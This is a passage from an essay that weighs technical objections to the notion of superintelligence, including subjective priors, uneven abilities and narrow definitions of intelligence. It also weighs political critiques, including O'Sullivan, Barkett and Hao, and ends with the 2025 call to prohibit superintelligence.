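Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the real score can go much more wrong than this. They imagine a language in which a very short program describes a world where any departure from some fixed routine leads to zero reward forever. An AIXI that starts with the beliefs this language implies will stick to the routine to avoid what they call "hell", as long as the routine yields a reasonably high reward. It never learns that the penalty isn't real, because it would have to leave the routine to find out. Measured in an ordinary language, such an AIXI can score close to the minimum. There is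 also a language in which an agent that does nothing scores almost the maximum. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

Pure prediction doesn't have this problem. Changing the language adds only a limited number of mistakes, because a predictor observes what happens whether or not its guess was correct. An agent observes only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad starting belief can last forever.

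An obvious objection is that nobody would use such a contrived language. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple languages would make little difference for highly intelligent machines. The 2015 paper accepts that its languages are unnatural, but finds no good way to define a natural one. One could require the language to be easy to translate into a standard language, but someone would still have to choose the standard. The formula therefore defines a different quantity for each opinion about which tasks are simple, and it provides no way to tell which opinion is right. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally, which avoids some of the difficulty.

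### Many dimensions

Critics had reached a similar conclusion without the mathematics. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine Wired, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which no person can do, but people don't consider squirrels smarter than humans.

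The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the argument more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Much like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. They then argue that nobody can sort and weight all those goals without making arbitrary choices. One way of sorting and weighting them might give a machine a score of 3.56, while an equally plausible way would give it a very different score. A test based on what people are good at would be biased too, since people can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

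They also point out that a graph of exploding intelligence needs a vertical axis, which they think nobody can draw without arbitrary choices. But the explosion Chalmers describes doesn't need such an axis. It is enough for machines to have one ability that helps them build successors with more of it, such as skill at AI research, and for other useful abilities to improve along with it.

Superintelligence doesn't require a single scale either. If the toy case also includes an agent Z that scores 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, Z beats X and Y at every task, so it comes first whatever the weights. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models how AI might change firms and wages, similarly defines a superintelligent AI as one that dominates the "convex hull" of human capabilities, meaning every human profile of abilities and every weighted average of such profiles.

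One agent can outperform another at every task only if the list of tasks is limited. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* contains a proof that no agent can dominate another across all the environments a computer could simulate. For any two agents that behave differently, an environment can lead up to the first situation in which their actions differ, then give either one the full reward forever and the other nothing. In an environment that punishes movement, for example, a rock does better than a highly intelligent person.

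Someone therefore has to decide which tasks count. Bostrom restricts his definition to domains "of interest", which means of interest to humans. Kelly is right that superintelligence isn't a natural quantity like mass, but a machine could still be better than people at nearly everything people care about.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a machine will surpass people at almost everything. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines are built differently from them, and they think a machine with broad but uneven abilities is much more likely. That may be true, but a machine far ahead in science, engineering and military planning could still bring about most of what Amodei hopes for and much of what Yudkowsky fears, even if it never learned household tasks such as folding laundry.

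### Separate intelligences

The psychologist Howard Gardner divides human intelligence into at least eight kinds: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, naturalistic, interpersonal and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) apply this theory to AI and argue that human-level intelligence can't be a single threshold, because it takes several forms and depends on context. Benchmarks mostly contain well-specified problems, whereas people often show their intelligence when goals conflict, information is missing and there is no right answer.

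Gardner's theory is controversial. Since 1904 psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests that human abilities have something in common. But these findings are only about humans, so they can't show that a machine's abilities will rise together.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates the abilities of several AI systems in eight areas. The systems differ in overall level but have broadly the same strengths and weaknesses. They are strongest in factual memory, language and social cognition, and weakest in planning actions, reasoning about how to use things, and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight). Human infants begin to show object permanence in their first year, long before they can talk.

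These results partly support both sides. Today's AI systems have similar profiles of strengths and weaknesses, so one number ranks them against one another reasonably well, but it is a poor way to compare them with people, whose strengths and weaknesses come in a different order.

### Intelligence outside the head

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, objected to the idea of an intelligence explosion in another 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence is always tied to a particular situation. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, would probably not survive on the seabed. He also argued that most of what makes people capable lies outside their brains, in language, tools, books and other people, so a better brain alone wouldn't achieve much.

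This is a good objection to a lone genius machine, but it is weaker against current systems, which developers train on the written record of human culture and give tools. If civilisation is what solves problems, a large group of AI systems that share their discoveries might solve them too.

Fletcher and Khan summarise a different argument from Chollet, who in 2019 defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He argued that developers can get good results on a task by using enormous amounts of training data, so the results alone are weak evidence of how well a system would cope with something unfamiliar.

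The mathematical results of 2026 show that these systems can do more than repeat stored answers. The results provide much less evidence about the systems' efficiency, because the systems had far more training data than any mathematician could read in a lifetime.

It isn't clear that efficiency belongs in the definition, though. Legg and Hutter leave it out. They argue that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. Efficiency also matters less for machines than for people. Every child has to learn to read from scratch, but once one AI system has learned a skill, however inefficiently, its owner can copy that skill to a million others.

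### Better equipment or a higher kind of mind?

Other critics accept that machines will outperform people but deny that this makes them superior minds. They say machines just have better equipment for the same kind of thinking. They argue that if a machine could explain its ideas to a patient listener, people could have had those ideas too, and that if it couldn't, nobody would have reason to call the ideas intelligent.

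The digital advantages that Genewein and colleagues list include speed, memory, perfect copying, moving to a better computer and sharing experiences directly. None of these is a new way of thinking, so they fit this view well.

But better equipment can be enough. Genewein and colleagues mention the recent translation of Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks, or more than 35,000 lines a day. A good programmer could have translated any of those lines, but nobody could have translated them all in that time. Likewise, an explanation that takes 200 years to follow can be understood in principle, but it is useless to a government that needs to know whether to trust a machine's advice.

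Being able to handle more information might even make a machine a worse thinker in one respect. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by Neil Lawrence that people form deep, simplified models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without that limit might never need to learn to form such models. Training on human writing seems to give machines some human abstractions, but nobody knows whether that is enough.

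The results of 2026 don't refute the equipment argument, because a proof that people can check and eventually understand isn't evidence of a mind beyond human understanding. But the argument can't show that superintelligence would be harmless. Some who make it conclude only that the danger would come from familiar faults acting very fast and on a huge scale. If so, people could at least study those faults in advance.

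### Uneven abilities

Researchers call AI "jagged" because it can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that seemed similar. These gaps are hard to predict, so a system can be very good on average and still be difficult to use.

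*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes a chess problem on which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, failed repeatedly. It kept the same approach even though it had already loaded software that could have checked whether its positions were valid. The paper attributes this to weak metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, but acknowledges that a newer model may solve this problem.

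*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) gives a more general explanation. It models training as a fixed budget that developers divide between abilities. If most of the budget goes to one ability, the others improve less, unless they share underlying structure with it. The theory fits the pattern in METR's results, where models do best at software and other tasks that a computer can mark, but also implies that developers could close many of the gaps by devoting more training to the weaker abilities.

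An average score can hide how much one weakness matters. Suppose a job has ten steps and fails if any step fails. One system succeeds 99 per cent of the time on nine steps but only 10 per cent on the last. Another succeeds about 90 per cent of the time on every step. Both average about 90 per cent per step, but if the steps are independent, the first system completes the job about 9 per cent of the time and the second about 35 per cent.

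| Who does the job | Average success per step | Chance of finishing the job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uneven system | 90 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Even system | 90 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Uneven system, with a person who does the last step 99 per cent reliably | 99 per cent | 90 per cent |

The uneven system is nearly useless alone, but it is the better choice if a person or another machine can make up for its weakness. A group of AI systems with different weaknesses could therefore be superhuman at a job that none of them could do alone, but systems with the same weakness couldn't help one another. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* reports similar profiles, which suggests that this is a problem today.

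Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn both sides against reading too much into single results. A ridiculous mistake doesn't prove that a machine lacks intelligence, any more than falling for an optical illusion proves that a person does. Nor does a high IQ score show that a machine has the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in people.

Of these objections, the one about uneven abilities depends most on how well machines perform, so future models could weaken it. It still holds so far in 2026. Even Genewein and colleagues, who expect superintelligence to be achievable, think progress may stay uneven, and that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks because its weakest abilities will develop last.

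### What "superhuman" leaves out

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) objects to calling AI "superhuman". She recalls asking the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. Being better than people at calculation, she argues, doesn't make a machine more than a person. She traces the confusion to a habit of measuring people by their economically valuable tasks, which leaves care, meaning and moral judgement out of the comparison and makes people look like slow, unreliable machines.

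Her complaint about economic value applies more to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter than to DeepMind's, which covers cognitive tasks in general. But a broader list of tasks doesn't fully answer her. Sitting with a dying friend, for example, isn't a task that a faster or more accurate visitor would do better. The Legg-Hutter formula can include any goal that a computer can express as a reward, but much of the value of that visit depends on who comes and why.

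Sullins, Van Heuveln and Zebrowski argue that people often confuse human intelligence, which is poorly defined, with human psychology more broadly. That distinction suggests replying to Vallor that "superhuman" in the technical sense means only better performance, so a chess program can be superhuman without being wiser or kinder than anyone. Vallor could answer that the public doesn't understand the word that way, and that companies promising AI companions encourage the confusion.

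Some of the abilities on her list can be observed in a machine's performance. The workplace study ranks social cognition among AI's strongest areas, while *Cognitive Dark Matter* lists understanding people's minds and feelings among AI's weaknesses. The two may be measuring different things, since answering questions about feelings is easier than responding well to a real person. Better models could settle that disagreement, but not whether a machine that always found the right words would care about the person who heard them.

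Vallor worries most about the effect on people. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The AI Mirror*, a review of her book of that name, quotes her prediction of a "gradual erosion of human moral and political confidence in ourselves and one another". Researchers could test this prediction, but a machine's proof in mathematics would not be evidence for or against it. Her objection to the word does not depend on what machines can do, so no benchmark can refute it. The objection does not refute forecasts of superintelligence either, because a machine could cure cancer or design a deadly virus without caring about anyone.

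## What do political critics say the visions leave out?

Critics from the humanities, the social sciences and journalism ask who gains money and authority by talking about superintelligence, and whose problems get less attention as a result. Most of them doubt that superintelligence is near, but much of their criticism would still apply if it arrived.

### O'Sullivan's argument

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes the case in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay that the magazine Noema published in December 2025. It is a polemic, but its argument fits into four steps:

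1. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited. Talk of superintelligence draws them away from harm that AI does now, for instance to warehouse workers whose every movement a program times.
2. The same talk makes one future look inevitable. Executives say that AGI is coming whether people like it or not, so people stop asking whether anyone should build it.
3. If the danger is extinction, and only a few companies understand it, those companies look like humanity's natural guardians. They gain capital, light regulation and the right to decide for everyone else.
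4. The prophecy is therefore "a strategy for power", whether or not machines ever surpass people, and the public should decide what kinds of AI to build.

O'Sullivan grants that Bostrom turned incoherent fears into a rigorous framework, and that the early theorists clarified real questions about control. He objects to what politicians and companies do with such ideas.

His evidence for the first step comes mostly from law and government. He cites Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which placed its firmest duties on developers of very large models. Only the British example holds up well. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned social scoring and most emotion recognition at work, both present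 harms of the kind O'Sullivan lists. A separate EU directive, which governments had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law, stops delivery and taxi apps from dismissing workers without a human decision. European legislators passed both laws during the years when talk of superintelligence was growing fastest.

On the second step, he observes that forecasters keep placing AGI five to twenty years away, which is near enough to justify investment and far enough to avoid accountability. This describes many older forecasts well, but it fits Altman and Pachocki's less well because they expect AI to be doing a significant share of OpenAI's research by March 2028, a prediction anyone will be able to check.

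O'Sullivan also calls the prophecy self-fulfilling, because expectations attract money and researchers. But investment can't produce something impossible. If funding can produce superintelligence, then papers about when it will arrive aren't the "speculative fiction" he calls them, and people who worry about it are worrying about something real.

For the third step, O'Sullivan turns to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within days. The episode supports O'Sullivan's fear that nobody, including their own directors, can restrain these companies. It is weaker evidence that talk of superintelligence gives them their power, because Microsoft's money and the staff's loyalty decided the outcome. O'Sullivan also says that people drop the rhetoric when it clashes with profit. He would need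 to show that the rhetoric had attracted the money, and its effect is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT's success.

### How a forecast becomes a claim to authority

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) tries to show in detail how such talk could confer authority. Barkett borrows the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study how science and politics shape each other. They define imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to deliver. The American "Atoms for Peace" programme promoted one such vision, built on nuclear power.

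An imaginary differs from an ordinary forecast in three ways. It describes how people ought to live as well as what will happen. It needs an institution to keep performing it in public, so the same essay would carry little weight from an anonymous blogger. And once it is widely accepted, people no longer notice its assumptions. Jasanoff and Kim developed the concept by studying states. Barkett worries that companies now perform imaginaries too, without answering to voters.

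Barkett compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000), and finds the same four rhetorical operations in both:

- **Self-exemption.** The writer disowns prophecy and then prophesies. Amodei dislikes it when AI leaders talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", but goes on to forecast the defeat of most diseases.
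- **Teleological naturalization.** The writer presents recent business decisions as the next step towards a goal that history already had. Altman moves from the Stone Age through farming and industry to an Intelligence Age, and says the path there is "paved with compute, energy, and human will".
- **Qualified acknowledgment.** The writer admits a risk and immediately absorbs it into the good news. Altman accepts that jobs will change, then writes, "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do".
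- **Implicit indispensability.** The writer makes his company essential without advertising it. Amodei names Anthropic only twice, yet nobody could reach the future he describes without a company like it.

According to Barkett, neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or obligations to investors, even though both writers are chief executives. Both also point to the sick and the poor, so that anyone who wants to slow AI development has to explain why those people should wait.

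Barkett is less fair about self-exemption. He proposes a sensible test for telling it from ordinary caution, which is whether the writer's admissions narrow the claims that follow. Barkett thinks Amodei's don't, and quotes him as open to 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years. But the quotation leaves out the rest of the sentence, where Amodei says he is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year. Barkett also reads the essay as promising a permanent triumph of liberal democracy. Amodei does hope for that, but he writes that he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and peace by itself. Both admissions narrow his claims, so they pass Barkett's test. Altman's phrase is ambiguous too, since people could decline to take a path that requires "human will".

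Barkett acknowledges that two texts are a small sample and that a close reading of them can't show whether anyone believed them. Barkett therefore treats the essays as attempts to establish an imaginary, not as proof that one has taken hold.

The central inference is also shaky. Barkett argues that because two rivals with different cultures wrote in the same way, the pattern must come partly from their companies' position. But Amodei was a vice-president at OpenAI before he left to co-found Anthropic, so he and Altman had shared a project and many colleagues and ideas. Other companies provide a rough check. Wu calls AGI inevitable, as the theory predicts, but he promotes Alibaba's cloud business in the same speech. Zuckerberg attacks his competitors and writes at length about what Meta will do. Modestly saying little about one's own company therefore looks more like a habit of two authors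 than a feature of the industry. Barkett does restrict the claim to companies with a strong public concern for safety and policy, but the theory then covers only the two companies it is based on.

Barkett concludes only that Altman's and Amodei's visions can't replace wider public deliberation, even if the two men are right. The paper proposes forums in which the companies would have to acknowledge their interests as their own and argue for them on equal terms with everyone else. Barkett admits that this would be harder for AI than for nuclear waste storage. Citizens can weigh up a plan for storing waste because experts can describe the options, whereas AI developers can't say precisely what they are building.

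### Promises with no due date

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes "deep hype", a slower kind of hype based on promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Ordinary hype ends when a product arrives and disappoints people, but nobody can check the promises of deep hype in the present. Nine uncertainties keep deep hype going. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people will use it for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

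Vagueness helps AGI's promoters because AGI could be a tutor, a scientist or a weapon, so if one use fails, they can always promise another. By contrast, a new kind of insulin has one purpose, and its makers have little left to sell if it doesn't work. This flexibility suits venture capitalists, who back unprofitable companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously. Investors and engineers fill in the missing details with what Belsunces Gonçalves calls "sociotechnical fictions", imagined things that people treat almost as facts because they come from scientists and engineers.

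Warnings about AI can serve the same purpose as hopeful visions of it. Altman, for instance, warned the US Senate about the dangers of advanced AI in May 2023. He could profit both from building AI and from addressing a problem it creates, because another of his ventures, Worldcoin, offers proof of identity for a world full of AI.

The theory explains well why investors stayed patient while nobody could define the goal, but some of the nine uncertainties have since shrunk. Belsunces Gonçalves says that AGI has no clear route to profit. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic already earn more than superforecasters expected, even though there is no agreement that they have built AGI. Altman also put a date on one prediction, that systems with novel insights would arrive in 2026, and it came true.

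The paper also says that AGI works as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", although elsewhere it treats feasibility as an open dispute. Its political argument would be sounder without that claim, since a company can gain influence from an uncertain promise even if it later keeps it. One of the paper's examples also wrongly places the open letter calling for a pause in AI development six days after the May 2023 Senate hearing, while dating the letter 22 March, almost eight weeks before the hearing.

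### An industry as an empire

The journalist Karen Hao is more concerned with what the promises cost. Her 2025 book *Empire of AI* compares the leading AI companies with colonial empires, and in an interview with The Intercept (2026) she set out four parallels:

- They take resources that belong to others, such as writers' work and people's private photographs.
- They rely on very badly paid labour.
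- They control knowledge, because they employ or fund most AI researchers.
- They claim a civilising mission and say an evil rival must not win. OpenAI's rival was once Google, and Silicon Valley's is now China.

An extract on the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao* page includes languages among the losses. Only a few languages have enough speakers and enough online text to train a large model well, so speakers of other languages have a growing reason to switch to English. Michigan Public (2026) reported in June that Pope Leo XIV has also warned that AI could become a new form of colonialism.

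Hao's comparison of AI companies to empires works best for labour and the civilising mission. It works badly for force, because empires conquered people who could not refuse, and Hao accepts in her book that AI companies don't use that kind of open violence. Her claim about knowledge also goes too far. She told The Intercept that the industry "actively" censors inconvenient research, yet Anthropic let METR examine it from the inside and publish the results, though the heavy redactions in METR's assessment give her complaint some support.

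Hao argues convincingly that the meaning of AGI changes. Altman describes it to consumers as a marvellous assistant and to Congress as a cure for cancer, while the agreement with Microsoft defined it by a sum of money. This is good evidence for O'Sullivan's view that a loosely defined term benefits whoever is using it.

Her book also contained a large error about water. It said a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, would use more than 1,000 times as much water as the town's residents. Hao (2025) explained in December that a government document had labelled the town's water use as litres when the figures were in cubic metres. Taken literally, the document implied that each of about 88,000 residents used 0.16 litres a day, less than a glass.

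With the units corrected, the data centre could draw up to 5.33 billion litres of water a year, about 1.05 times the 5.10 billion that residents used. Masley, whose criticism prompted the correction, puts the ratio at only 0.22 in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*. Hao kept Google's maximum because researchers haven't agreed on how much to reduce it, but changed her wording to say that the centre "could" use that much. Residents still have reason to object to a data centre that might double the demand for their water, but a reader who remembers only the first figure will think the problem is a thousand times worse than it is.

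### Checking the omissions

Political critics say the visions leave out workers, surveillance, energy and the people superintelligence is supposed to help. This criticism is much stronger for some of these than for others.

**Data workers** are the clearest omission. Neither essay Barkett compares mentions them. People in Kenya, Venezuela and elsewhere label the text and images that AI systems learn from, and some of them spend their days looking at violence and sexual abuse so that a model can learn to recognise it. Hao says they earn a couple of dollars a day, or sometimes nothing. Time reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers labelling such text for OpenAI through a contractor took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* counts these workers among the collateral damage of AI's expansion.

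The visions do discuss **jobs**. In 2023, OpenAI researchers and a colleague at the University of Pennsylvania estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 per cent of American workers. Amodei treats mass unemployment as one of the main dangers in his 2026 essay. O'Sullivan's narrower complaint is that people debate whether AI will abolish work but overlook the workers whose jobs it already makes worse. In Amazon's warehouses, he writes, handheld devices set workers' routes, monitor their toilet breaks and automatically fire those who fall behind. He says such systems already govern the working days of millions of people.

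**Surveillance** appears in the visions, but mostly as something a dictator might do with powerful AI. O'Sullivan correctly answers that governments already use facial recognition on protesters and software to predict where crimes will happen, and that neither requires general intelligence. He is less careful when he says that social credit systems score citizens' trustworthiness. China, the usual example, has no single national score for individuals and relies heavily on blacklists, for instance of people who ignore court orders.

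**Electricity** is the easiest to measure. The visions don't leave it out, since energy is one of the things that pave Altman's path, but they treat it as a supply to secure, while the critics ask who bears the cost. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published by the International Energy Agency in April 2026, the relevant figures are these:

| Measure | Figure |
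| --- | --- |
| Electricity used by all data centres, 2025 | 485 terawatt-hours, up 17 per cent in a year |
| Growth at AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 50 per cent |
| Projected use by all data centres, 2030 | 950 terawatt-hours, about 3 per cent of world demand |
| Projected emissions, 2035 | About 350 million tonnes, or 2 per cent of the electricity sector's total |

In November the agency put the 2030 figure at 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

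On these numbers, O'Sullivan's phrase "destroying the world to save it" is an exaggeration, but a small share of the world's electricity can still be a heavy burden in one place. Hao says Musk's data centre in Memphis runs on 35 gas turbines. O'Sullivan says it emits 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and other hazardous pollutants in a largely Black, working-class neighbourhood.

The projections also assume that the companies will fall well short of their ambitions. Hao reports that Altman aims to build 250 gigawatts of data centres by 2033. If these ran constantly, they would use about 2,190 terawatt-hours a year, four and a half times what all the world's data centres used in 2025.

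Companies often reply that AI will save at least as much energy as it uses. The IEA partly supports this. It estimates that already documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption, if energy companies overcome obstacles such as a lack of digital skills. That is several times what data centres are likely to use in 2030. But these savings come from work that does not require superintelligence, such as tuning industrial processes.

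**The intended beneficiaries** had no part in writing the visions. Amodei suggests that AI could help sub-Saharan Africa reach China's current income per person within a decade, which would take growth of about 20 per cent a year. Barkett points out that both essays present people in poor countries as the reason for building AI, while others decide what to build and which risks to accept. In an interview published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, Hao argues that calling poor countries "data rich" invites companies to extract their data.

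Barkett's objection matters much more for AI's risks than for its benefits. People can benefit from something they didn't help design. A malaria vaccine works just as well if no one from a malarial country sat on the manufacturer's board. But if AI companies' own staff are right that AI might kill everyone, the companies are risking billions of people's lives without asking them.

Critics in rich countries can overlook the same things. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) argues that neither the contrast between utopia and dystopia nor the usual focus on immediate harms captures what AI may do in the Global South. One of its examples is misinformation in Kenya, which was a serious problem before large language models existed.

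### Do stories about extinction distract people?

O'Sullivan's first step depends on a claim that many others have made, that fears of an AI catastrophe draw attention away from other risks. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a paper on how the public debates large risks, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho says that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed political and economic risks.

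Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

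Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

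The stories about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the stories' effect on people's views of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The values in the last column account for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. By convention, a result is significant if this value is below 0.05.

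| What people rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
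| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are positive, whereas most would be negative if extinction stories crowded out other worries. The exception, a fall in perceived impact in the second study, narrowly missed significance but did not recur in the larger third study. The third study's figures imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the same effect, so any loss of concern is probably small. People in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

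The experiments are good evidence against the idea that worrying about extinction stops people from worrying about bias. They are much weaker evidence about institutions, because participants read five headlines once, whereas O'Sullivan is writing about years of funding, research careers and legislation. People can worry about both problems at once, but money that a foundation spends on one is not available for the other. O'Sullivan says that donors linked to effective altruism have steered researchers towards AI safety, but he doesn't compare budgets over time, which could test the claim.

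Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks doesn't necessarily make people less alert to present ones. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and recommends assuming in general that claims of such distraction are false, but three experiments on opinion can't justify that assumption.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They say messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern. If they are right, talking about extinction would be a rather poor way for a company to distract the public from present harms.

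### When a warning suits the person who gives it

O'Sullivan says the companies' story calls for "minimal regulation". Some people who talk about superintelligence do want that, but others want to stop the companies from building it. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos. MIRI, which warns of extinction, wants an international agreement to halt AI development or regulate it strictly. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks fears about AI are mistaken and rejects regulation. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes his claim that slowing AI down would be "a form of murder". DAIR, a research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, concentrates on present harms and wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems.

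In this sample, the hostility to regulation comes from the writer who dismisses the danger. O'Sullivan's third step is too simple, because belief in the danger has led people to demand opposite things. He could reply that MIRI's plan would still leave decisions to a few experts and governments. Oldenburg and Papyshev share that worry, and say people who warn of extinction tend to favour centralised control. They also find fatalism among the critics, some of whom think AI's harms are too fundamental for reform to fix.

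The companies gain from some of their warnings. Saying that a technology might end the world makes it sound worth owning, and a rule that only a rich company can afford to follow protects that company from smaller rivals. This is a good reason to discount what a chief executive says about the danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. It makes sense to consult people with different interests, such as Coxon, who resigned, or Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to shut down the projects that such warnings supposedly promote.

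Amodei's writing is hard to reconcile with O'Sullivan's dismissal of Anthropic's concern for safety as theatre. His 2026 essay is almost entirely about risks, including the risk that an AI company might seize power. Even in his hopeful 2024 essay, he admits that he is less confident about AI reducing inequality than about it inventing new technology. Barkett concedes that Amodei engages with risk more substantively than Altman does. But writing about concentrated power doesn't reduce it, and Amodei still runs one of these AI companies.

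O'Sullivan thinks his demand for public control is justified whether or not superintelligence arrives. The demand becomes much more urgent if the companies are right about what they are building. Many people who wouldn't ask for a vote on a slightly better chatbot would want one on a technology that Hubinger and others at Anthropic think could kill everyone.

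## Does AI development have to aim at superintelligence?

O'Sullivan and Barkett treat talk of inevitability as a way to close off debate, but there is also an argument that superintelligence is inevitable. If one developer stops, rivals will carry on. Each improvement is worth having for its own sake, and there is no clear point at which to stop. If this argument is right, it hardly matters whether anyone chooses superintelligence as a goal.

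### Rivals, small gains and a missing line

Vinge argued in 1993 that a ban would only let someone else build superintelligence first, and developers still reason this way. An invented example shows what the argument assumes. Two countries each decide whether to race or stop. If both stop, each scores 6, for the ordinary benefits of AI. If only one races, it scores 10 and the other scores 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected score is 5. But if either country races, there is some risk of a catastrophe in which both score −100.

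| Country A | Country B | A's average score if the risk is 1 per cent | A's average score if the risk is 10 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops | Stops | 6 | 6 |
| Races | Stops | 8.9 | −1 |
| Stops | Races | −1 | −10 |
| Races | Races | 3.95 | −5.5 |

At a risk of 1 per cent, A does better by racing, whatever B does. At 10 per cent, A should still race if B does, but should stop if B stops. With these scores, the change comes at about 3.6 per cent. Competition therefore forces a race only if the countries think the danger is small or can't trust each other to stop. A race between companies is easier to stop than one between countries, because a government can stop every company on its territory at once.

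The argument from small gains applies even without competition between developers. A model that is slightly better at finding software bugs or designing drugs is useful straight away, so stopping always means giving up the next useful model. There is also no obvious last safe step, because Morris et al. and Genewein et al. set very different thresholds for superintelligence.

But laws often set limits where there is no natural boundary. A driver just under the legal alcohol limit is hardly safer than one just over it, and the limit works because the police can measure alcohol levels. For AI, the lack of an agreed measurement is a bigger problem than the lack of a natural boundary. Small gains also explain only how developers might reach superintelligence without aiming for it, and OpenAI and Meta have named it as their goal.

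### The 2025 call for a prohibition

In October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* consists of one sentence after a short preamble. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which governments should lift only once two conditions hold:

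1. Scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably".
2. The public strongly supports building it.

The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would therefore leave most existing AI unaffected.

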